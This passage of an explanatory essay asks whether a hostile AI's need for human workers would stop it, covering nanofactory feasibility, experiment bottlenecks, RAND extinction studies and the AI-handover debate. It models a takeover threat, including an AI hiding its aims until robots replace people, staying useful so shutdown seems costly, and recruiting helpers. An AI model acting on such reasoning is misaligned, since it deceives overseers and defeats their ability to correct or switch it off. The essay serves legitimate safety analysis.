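The heat problem rules out only some designs. The shortage of materials matters most for machines that have to survive in the wild. An AI that wanted the machines only as workers could keep them in tanks and feed them, but something would then have to supply the tanks.

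### Building with single atoms

Yudkowsky called his imagined machines "diamondoid bacteria", after stiff, diamond-like materials. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by titotal, who simulates nanoscale physics professionally, examines how close anyone has come to building them. titotal found that Yudkowsky had apparently coined the phrase in 2021, but that it refers to a real line of research. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s, planned four stages: placing atoms on diamond, assembling complex structures, running many assemblers at once, and building a factory that could copy itself. It expected to finish the first three by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

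It did not complete the first. Nearly all its members worked on theory, and one of their papers shows why the task is hard. It describes a tool they designed to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool can't grip anything at that scale, so it has to form a chemical bond with the atoms and then break it. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the wall and then tearing your hand away. In the simulation, the better of two tools pulled the atoms back off the surface four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, the atoms stayed in place every time, which titotal found hard to believe. Two such tools would also fuse if they touched, so a factory would have to keep them apart.

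The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. It had obtained only a few images of the surface, which were too blurred to show whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team then switched to silicon and flipped an atomic-scale mechanical switch.

Other nanotechnology has gone further. Chemists have made a molecular arm that picks up a smaller molecule and puts it down elsewhere, and one team used a robot made of folded DNA to target tumours in mice. Researchers have also built molecular cars, but their top speed is 300 nanometres an hour, so they would take about eight years to cross the width of a finger. In 2023, however, Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used a microscope's tip to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure from atoms.

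titotal guessed that Drexler's kind of nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. Earlier forecasts were much too optimistic. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010. This history is good evidence that diamond machines are difficult, but one small, underfunded project says little about other materials or about what a much larger effort could do.

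### Trial and error

Yudkowsky's story also seems to assume that the machines would work almost the first time. *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to him on the forum LessWrong, argues that they would not. Engineers sometimes build things quickly, as when Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, but such projects draw on decades of earlier work. Technologies with little to draw on take much longer. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Vaccines based on messenger RNA reached mass production 36 years after scientists first made the molecule in a laboratory. *Contra EY* predicts that an AI would need people for at least 30 years, because it would depend on them to carry out its experiments.

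The 30-year figure is not very reliable. As one commenter pointed out, some of these inventions waited for better materials, or for anyone to work on them seriously, so the dates don't measure how many experiments the inventors needed. An AI would also start with a knowledge of physics and chemistry that earlier inventors lacked. But another commenter, who expected AI to work faster than people, agreed that it would need a lot of trial and error.

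Better simulation could replace some experiments. *Contra EY* objected in 2022 that AlphaFold could not predict how several proteins fit together or how they bind to other molecules. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts both, though not perfectly. A designer can also avoid what it cannot predict by building only from parts it understands well. Simulation still has limits, because nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for large groups of atoms, and even approximate solutions can take days or weeks on a supercomputer.

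Small errors also add up. Suppose a design has 473 parts, one for each gene in the Venter Institute's bacterium, and each has an independent 99% chance of working as intended. The chance that they all work the first time is

0.99⁴⁷³ ≈ 0.9%.

If each part is 99.9% reliable, the chance rises to 62%. A designer whose predictions are less accurate can go back to trial and error, testing the parts separately and replacing the ones that fail.

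An AI could also choose its experiments better. Suppose a failure has 1,000 equally likely explanations and each test takes a month. Checking them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, or 42 years. If every test can rule out half of the remaining explanations, the AI needs only ten tests, or ten months. Even a far smarter AI couldn't reliably rule out more than half with each yes-or-no test. With enough equipment, however, it could test all 1,000 explanations at once and finish in a month. Working in parallel helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

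### When only the thinking gets faster

Suppose a project would take people 30 years, with 15 spent thinking and 15 spent on experiments. If the thinking became instant and nothing else changed, the project would still take 15 years, so faster thinking alone could at most double its speed.

| Thinking | Experiments | Time for the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | No faster | 16.5 years | 1.8 times |
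| Instant | No faster | 15 years | 2 times |
| Instant | 5 times faster | 3 years | 10 times |
| Instant | 30 times faster | 6 months | 60 times |

Past the second row, only faster or fewer experiments help. But the half-and-half split could change. People often run an experiment because it is easier than working out the answer, and an AI that could think with almost no effort would work out more answers without experiments.

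In the comments on titotal's essay, Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed about how far this could go. Kokotajlo guesses there is about a 50% chance that a million superintelligences could invent something like a self-copying factory within a few years, but only a 5% chance that they could invent a diamond version. titotal agrees that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is very probably possible, but guesses that even a million superintelligences would not build a nanofactory that fast, because experiments run by people would go at a human pace, and an automated laboratory would probably take more than a few years to build.

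Kokotajlo thinks such a laboratory might take less than a year, or a few years at most, if the AIs had an obedient nation working for them. titotal doubts that everyone in that nation would keep quiet. Both say their numbers are guesses. If experiments took up half of titotal's 60 years, finishing in two years would require them to go 15 times faster, even if thinking were instant.

### AI in laboratories today

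So far, AI has sped up the thinking in scientific research much more than the experiments. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain in *AI in Science* (2026), who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Someone who normally works 40 hours a week could therefore do the same work in about 33, or about 1.2 times as fast. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026). About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% had a smaller one.

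Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The time savings are also the scientists' own estimates, and 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking the AI's output. Checking is harder in some fields than in others. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist who wants to check a prediction about a protein has to make the protein and test it.

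AI can already reduce the number of tests needed in some work. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. At those rates, researchers would test about three to five designs for each success instead of seven to ten. That means much less testing at one early step of drug development, but it doesn't shorten the later steps. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026) describes two AI systems that did weeks or months of reading and analysis in hours. One, Robin, identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness, but doctors would still have to follow patients long enough to learn whether it worked.

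Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) estimates how much scientific output could grow if AI did everything except the physical work. In biology, chemistry and materials science, researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks, so if AI did the rest, the same people could do 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's model holds the budget constant, rather than the number of people, and gives three to four times as much output, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic estimates AI could multiply scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026). In fields such as computing and mathematics, the figure is 15 to 16 times. With present AI, it is only 1.4 times for chemistry and about 2 for computing. These figures leave out some costs, such as equipment and materials. They also measure total output, so a fourfold increase could mean four times as many projects that each take as long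 as before.

Automated laboratories could speed up the physical work too. In 2023 researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made most of nearly 60 chosen compounds in 17 days, although other chemists soon disputed whether any of the compounds were new. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported letting GPT-5 plan experiments for an automated laboratory. The system ran more than 36,000 reactions in six rounds and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%, though people still prepared and loaded the materials.

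That is about 6,000 reactions a round, far more than a person could do by hand, but GPT-5 had to wait for each round to finish before it could learn from the results. The work also suited automation unusually well because the reactions were small and similar. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive and can run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. These laboratories may improve quickly, but nobody has yet shown a speed-up close to 15-fold across a whole project, from an idea to a new kind of working machine.

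## Whether needing people would stop a hostile AI

As long as laboratories, power stations and chip factories need human staff, every AI depends on people. Sceptics often conclude from this that even a hostile AI would have to keep people alive, because it would stop running soon after they died, and that people could stop it by refusing to work for it or by switching it off. These conclusions need separate arguments, because an AI could have good reason to keep people alive even if they had no way to stop it.

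### Szilard and the atomic bomb

In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, a May 2023 essay for his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee finds it plausible that AI systems will improve themselves until they are smarter than people. But he doubts that AI will manage without people any time soon. He argues that controlling the world also takes workers, materials and infrastructure, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them.

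Lee compares such an AI to the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could power a new kind of bomb. Szilard could not build one alone. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, and the American government then spent billions of dollars and employed tens of thousands of people. When the bombs were ready in 1945, President Truman decided how to use them. Szilard organised a petition that July urging restraint, and 70 scientists signed it, but Truman never saw it. An AI that thought of a new weapon would also need people to build it, and those people might keep it for themselves.

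Lee thinks an AI would need accomplices who worked with it for months or years and kept the secret from their friends and families. He finds it hard to imagine many people being so loyal to something they could never meet. If the AI killed everyone instead, the staff of Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon would die too, and the internet would soon stop working.

Szilard's story does show that inventing a weapon is different from controlling it. But Truman had not invented the bomb either, and he depended on the thousands of people who had built it, most of them without knowing what it was. He controlled it because of his position in an organisation that people obeyed. An AI that gained such a position, or advised the person who held it, could use people's work in the same way, without needing any accomplices who were loyal to it.

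Lee proposes keeping people in charge of the physical world as a defence. He would take the computers that run power plants off the internet, keep human operators in control of weapons, and be cautious about robots. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 200,000 Ukrainians, but utility workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. Lee concedes that robots could make a takeover more plausible in a few decades, but he expects people to have plenty of time to change course, which assumes they would notice the danger and still be able to act on it.

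### RAND's search for a route to extinction

RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, tested a narrower claim in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to humanity's existence.

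The team assumed that an AI was trying to cause extinction and asked only whether it could succeed. They considered nuclear war, disease and climate change, and counted a scenario as extinction only if nobody survived, since a few thousand people might eventually restore the population. This is a very demanding standard. Something that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave

0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 survivors.

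They concluded that nuclear war would probably not kill everyone. They could not rule out extinction by the other two routes, but thought either would be extremely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident. People would scatter and isolate themselves, so an AI would have to keep pursuing them long after society had begun to collapse.

According to Vermeer, an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause human extinction. It would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, get people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating without people to support it. This supports the sceptics, because present AI clearly can't meet the last condition. But Vermeer's team also found it plausible that somebody could create an AI that meets all four, perhaps without meaning to.

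One fair objection is that a more capable AI might find a method that the RAND team did not consider, though nobody can check an argument that relies on an unknown method. A stronger objection is that extinction is the wrong test, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. RAND found that AI could still cause considerable devastation if people gave it enough access and power to make decisions, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

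### Rulers who depend on the people they rule

In May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed as many as 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. The Dutch army surrendered within hours. It had also lost soldiers in four days of fighting, and the German army was already in the country. An AI would first need forces that people feared as much, but it would not need to kill most people to make the rest give in.

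Rulers can also depend completely on their subjects. Around 1900, about 1,000 members of the Indian Civil Service, nearly all of them British, governed some 300 million people. Indians grew the food, ran the trains, staffed the offices and made up most of the police and the army. Mohandas Gandhi argued in 1909 that the British held India only because Indians cooperated with them. In 1920 he called on Indians to leave government schools, courts and jobs, but he ended the campaign in 1922 after a crowd killed 22 policemen. Britain did not leave until 1947, after the Second World War had greatly weakened it.

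British rule in India required Indian cooperation, as Gandhi said, yet it lasted for generations. Most Indians could not safely refuse alone, and organising millions to refuse together was slow and difficult. An AI that had taken control could rely on the same difficulty. It could also pay some people to police the others, as the British did.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), discusses a 2023 essay in which Blake Richards and others argue that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity. They say people are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to people. The comparison offers limited comfort. People would die without plants and do keep them alive, but they also decide which ones grow and where, and they clear forests when they have other uses for the land.

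### Waiting until people are no longer necessary

A hostile AI that needs people now may not need them later. If it plans ahead, its dependence gives it a reason to cooperate until robots can do the work it needs people for. Until then, it would look just like an AI with no hostile aims.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of taking control if it acts today, and a 60% chance if it waits ten years. Each year of waiting brings a 5% risk that somebody discovers its aims or replaces it. Its chance of success if it waits is

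0.95¹⁰ × 0.6 ≈ 0.36,

more than three times as high as if it acts now. Waiting remains the better choice unless the yearly risk is above about 16%. People can therefore make patience less attractive by inspecting AI systems more thoroughly, or by replacing them often.

AI companies already release new models every few months. Unless a hostile model that was about to be replaced expected its successor to share its aims, it would have little to gain from waiting. It might act early, when it was more likely to fail. A failed attempt could do great harm, but it would also warn people, which a patient AI would avoid doing.

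The ten years help only if people use them well. People could learn how to detect an AI's hidden aims, or decide which work machines should never do alone. They could also build the robots that would remove an AI's need for human help, as ordinary commercial incentives encourage them to do. Lee expects a takeover to be slow, which is reassuring only if people see it coming.

### An AI that does not mind stopping

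Both halves of the sceptics' argument assume that the AI wants to keep running. Most goals would give it a reason to, since a system that has been switched off cannot pursue anything. Swoboda and colleagues therefore describe self-preservation as useful for almost any goal. But it is useful only as a means, so an AI whose goal was to bring about one particular event would have no further use for electricity once that event had happened.

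Pilots offer a rough parallel. Passengers are much safer because pilots depend on the aircraft for their own lives. This protects passengers from almost every pilot, but not from one who wants to die. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his plane and killed all 150 people on board.

An AI that valued its survival could also misjudge what it needed. For example, it might expect stocks of spare parts to last until its robots were ready, and find out too late that one essential component had run out. Workers' tacit knowledge is easy to overlook, which makes such errors more likely.

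If RAND is right that killing the last survivors would take a long campaign, an AI that lost power within weeks would probably leave many people alive. To cause extinction, even an AI that didn't care about its own future would have to keep running until it had finished. But an AI could still kill most of humanity before it failed, and its need for people would not prevent that.

### When people could use their leverage

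Sceptics have a stronger argument when they say that people *could* stop an AI that depended on them. Swoboda and colleagues set out this argument in terms of "checkpoints", points at which humanity could intervene. People could decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, deny it access to weapons, or switch it off.

Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists unconvincing. They think it would probably find ways to get resources without human help, because it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people and break into computers. Their examples do not show this, since the AI would still have to pay people to repair power lines, and breaking into computers does not produce chips. But the examples do show that it might get people to work for it without their informed consent, in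 which case nobody at a checkpoint would know they were in a position to stop it.

An AI's dependence on people gives them leverage only if they know it is hostile. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off, but they might well notice that something was wrong without knowing what. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many also thought that if an AI was responsible, it had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

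People would then have to agree on what to do. Suppose an AI can run in any of ten countries, and each country independently has a 90% chance of shutting it down. The chance that all ten shut it down is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Countries influence one another, so the real figure could be much higher or lower, but a single refusal could keep the AI running. Swoboda and colleagues point out that when an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI, no leading company joined. They think the most promising checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence, but even then people would have to recognise the danger and cooperate.

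Workers must also be able to refuse, and their refusal has to matter. In 1974 a strike in Northern Ireland brought down the regional government in two weeks, largely because power-station workers cut the electricity. When about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the government dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work kept much of the system running. The outcomes differed partly because the controllers were easier to replace. If 10,000 people can do a job and an AI needs only 1,000 of them, more than 9,000 have to refuse before the work suffers. If only 12 people can do it and the AI needs ten, three refusals are enough to disrupt the work.

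Switching off the computers would take fewer people than a general strike, but those people would have to know which computers to switch off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful AI systems run across many machines, so no single switch would shut one down. Companies are experimenting with ways to detect suspicious agents and cut off their resources, but researchers do not yet know whether these would work on a system designed to evade them.

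Finally, people must be willing to bear the cost of losing the AI. Let *p* be the probability that it is hostile, *H* the harm it would do if people left it on, and *C* the cost of switching it off. If switching it off would certainly work, it is worth doing when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*.

If a takeover would be 1,000 times as bad as losing the AI, people should act as soon as *p*, the probability that the AI is hostile, is above 0.1%. But suppose they come to rely on the AI for hospitals, food deliveries and the power grid, so that losing it would be 100 times as bad as before. They would then need to be more than 10% sure that it was hostile. An AI could raise this threshold by being useful, and keep people's estimate of *p* low by behaving well.

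Stopping an AI that had already spread around the world could do far more damage. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three extreme measures that the United States could in principle take alone and at short notice. He concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable or effective and could severely damage systems that people need, so prevention matters most. His conclusion applies to an AI that could already survive without human maintainers. He did not examine more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which might be enough against an AI confined to a few known buildings.

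### How many helpers an AI would need

A hostile AI would not need everyone's help. If keeping AI running takes 30 million people, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, that is

30,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.4%

of humanity. If robots reduced the number to 10,000, it would be one person in 800,000. An appeal to the whole world could fail with almost everybody and still find that many volunteers.

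Volunteers also need the right skills. If 1% of people would knowingly help a hostile AI, it would have 80 million volunteers, far more than it needs. But if the work takes 30 million trained specialists, and only 30 million people have the training, the same 1% would supply just 300,000. The table shows how this shortfall changes as robots take over more of the work, assuming the number of trained people stays at 30 million.

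| Helpers needed | Share of humanity | Willing specialists, compared with the number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1 in 270 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 | 30% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 27,000 | Just enough |
| 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 30 times as many |

With these numbers, ordinary refusal stops the AI while it needs millions of helpers, but not once it needs fewer than 300,000. The 1% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. The AI could also pay, deceive or force people who would not volunteer, so refusal would stop working sooner.

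Even if enough people overall were willing to help the AI, it could lack workers for the jobs that are hardest to fill. If only 500 people in the world know how to maintain a certain machine and 1% of them are willing to help, the AI has five. If it needs 20, it would have to get the other 15 in some other way, train replacements or find a substitute for the machine. The helpers must also be in the right places, and moving thousands of specialists around the world would attract attention unless the AI already controlled the companies that employed them. A small group in a narrow part of the supply chain could therefore have far more leverage than its size suggests, if its members knew what was going on.

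By the same sums, an AI that needed people would have a strong reason not to kill them indiscriminately. If a disaster spared one person in 10,000 at random, only about 3,000 of the 30 million specialists would survive. They would be scattered across the world, and many would be busy finding food. Even an AI that needed only 10,000 helpers would have to choose and protect them beforehand, along with the people who fed and cared for them. As long as an AI depends on people, this is good protection against human extinction, at least if the AI plans ahead and wants to keep running.

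### Handing over control by choice

People might give an AI the help it needed because they thought they should. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to pay attention to what people want. The effects reinforce each other, since whoever gains wealth from AI can use that wealth to influence laws and culture, which then favour more automation.

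If being needed protects people, as the sceptics argue, then every job they hand over to machines removes some of that protection. Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from a few AI companies. If everyone else refused to pay taxes, it would lose only 10%, so threatening to do so would give them little leverage. But people can keep their influence without being economically necessary. In many countries, governments protect pensioners' incomes because pensioners vote, even though they no longer work. It is much less certain that voting would be enough if machines also did the work of the police, the army and the civil service.

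AI leaders argued publicly about such a handover in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed sources, but it also quoted a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. The argument for handing over authority is that once an AI is demonstrably better than anyone at preventing deaths, refusing to let it decide could be irrational or even unethical.

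Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

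Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei used the same words about letting AI govern. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that greater efficiency or security would never justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks it is often desirable to automate further. Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

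Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. All these executives run competing companies and have commercial reasons to sound reassuring, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would do.

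Amodei's distinction is useful, but its two sides can be hard to separate. A welfare office that uses AI to assess claims has automated a task. If it then dismisses everyone who knows how to assess a claim, the minister can still give orders but may no longer be able to tell whether the AI is following them. Enough changes like this could amount to handing over government, even though nobody decided to do so.

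Some people in the industry already think a handover is coming. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus". In a Harvard lecture in October, he said people held this view because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they thought it good, and he urged his audience to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. It was not his preferred outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, and says the idea is extremely unpopular with the public.

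These people want to hand control to a benevolent AI. They would presumably refuse a hostile one if they could recognize it, but a capable hostile AI would try to appear benevolent. Many of these people work at the companies that build and run the most powerful systems, so they have the skills and access that such an AI would need most.

Nobody in the dispute has offered a detailed way to build a superintelligence and stay in charge of it. Boaz Barak suggests using AI to monitor AI and keeping trustworthy systems ahead of hostile ones, but he thinks people will quickly lose control on the present path. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that most AI companies know handing control to AI is a bad solution but have no better one. Mowshowitz knows of only one alternative that is no worse, which is not to build superintelligent AI.
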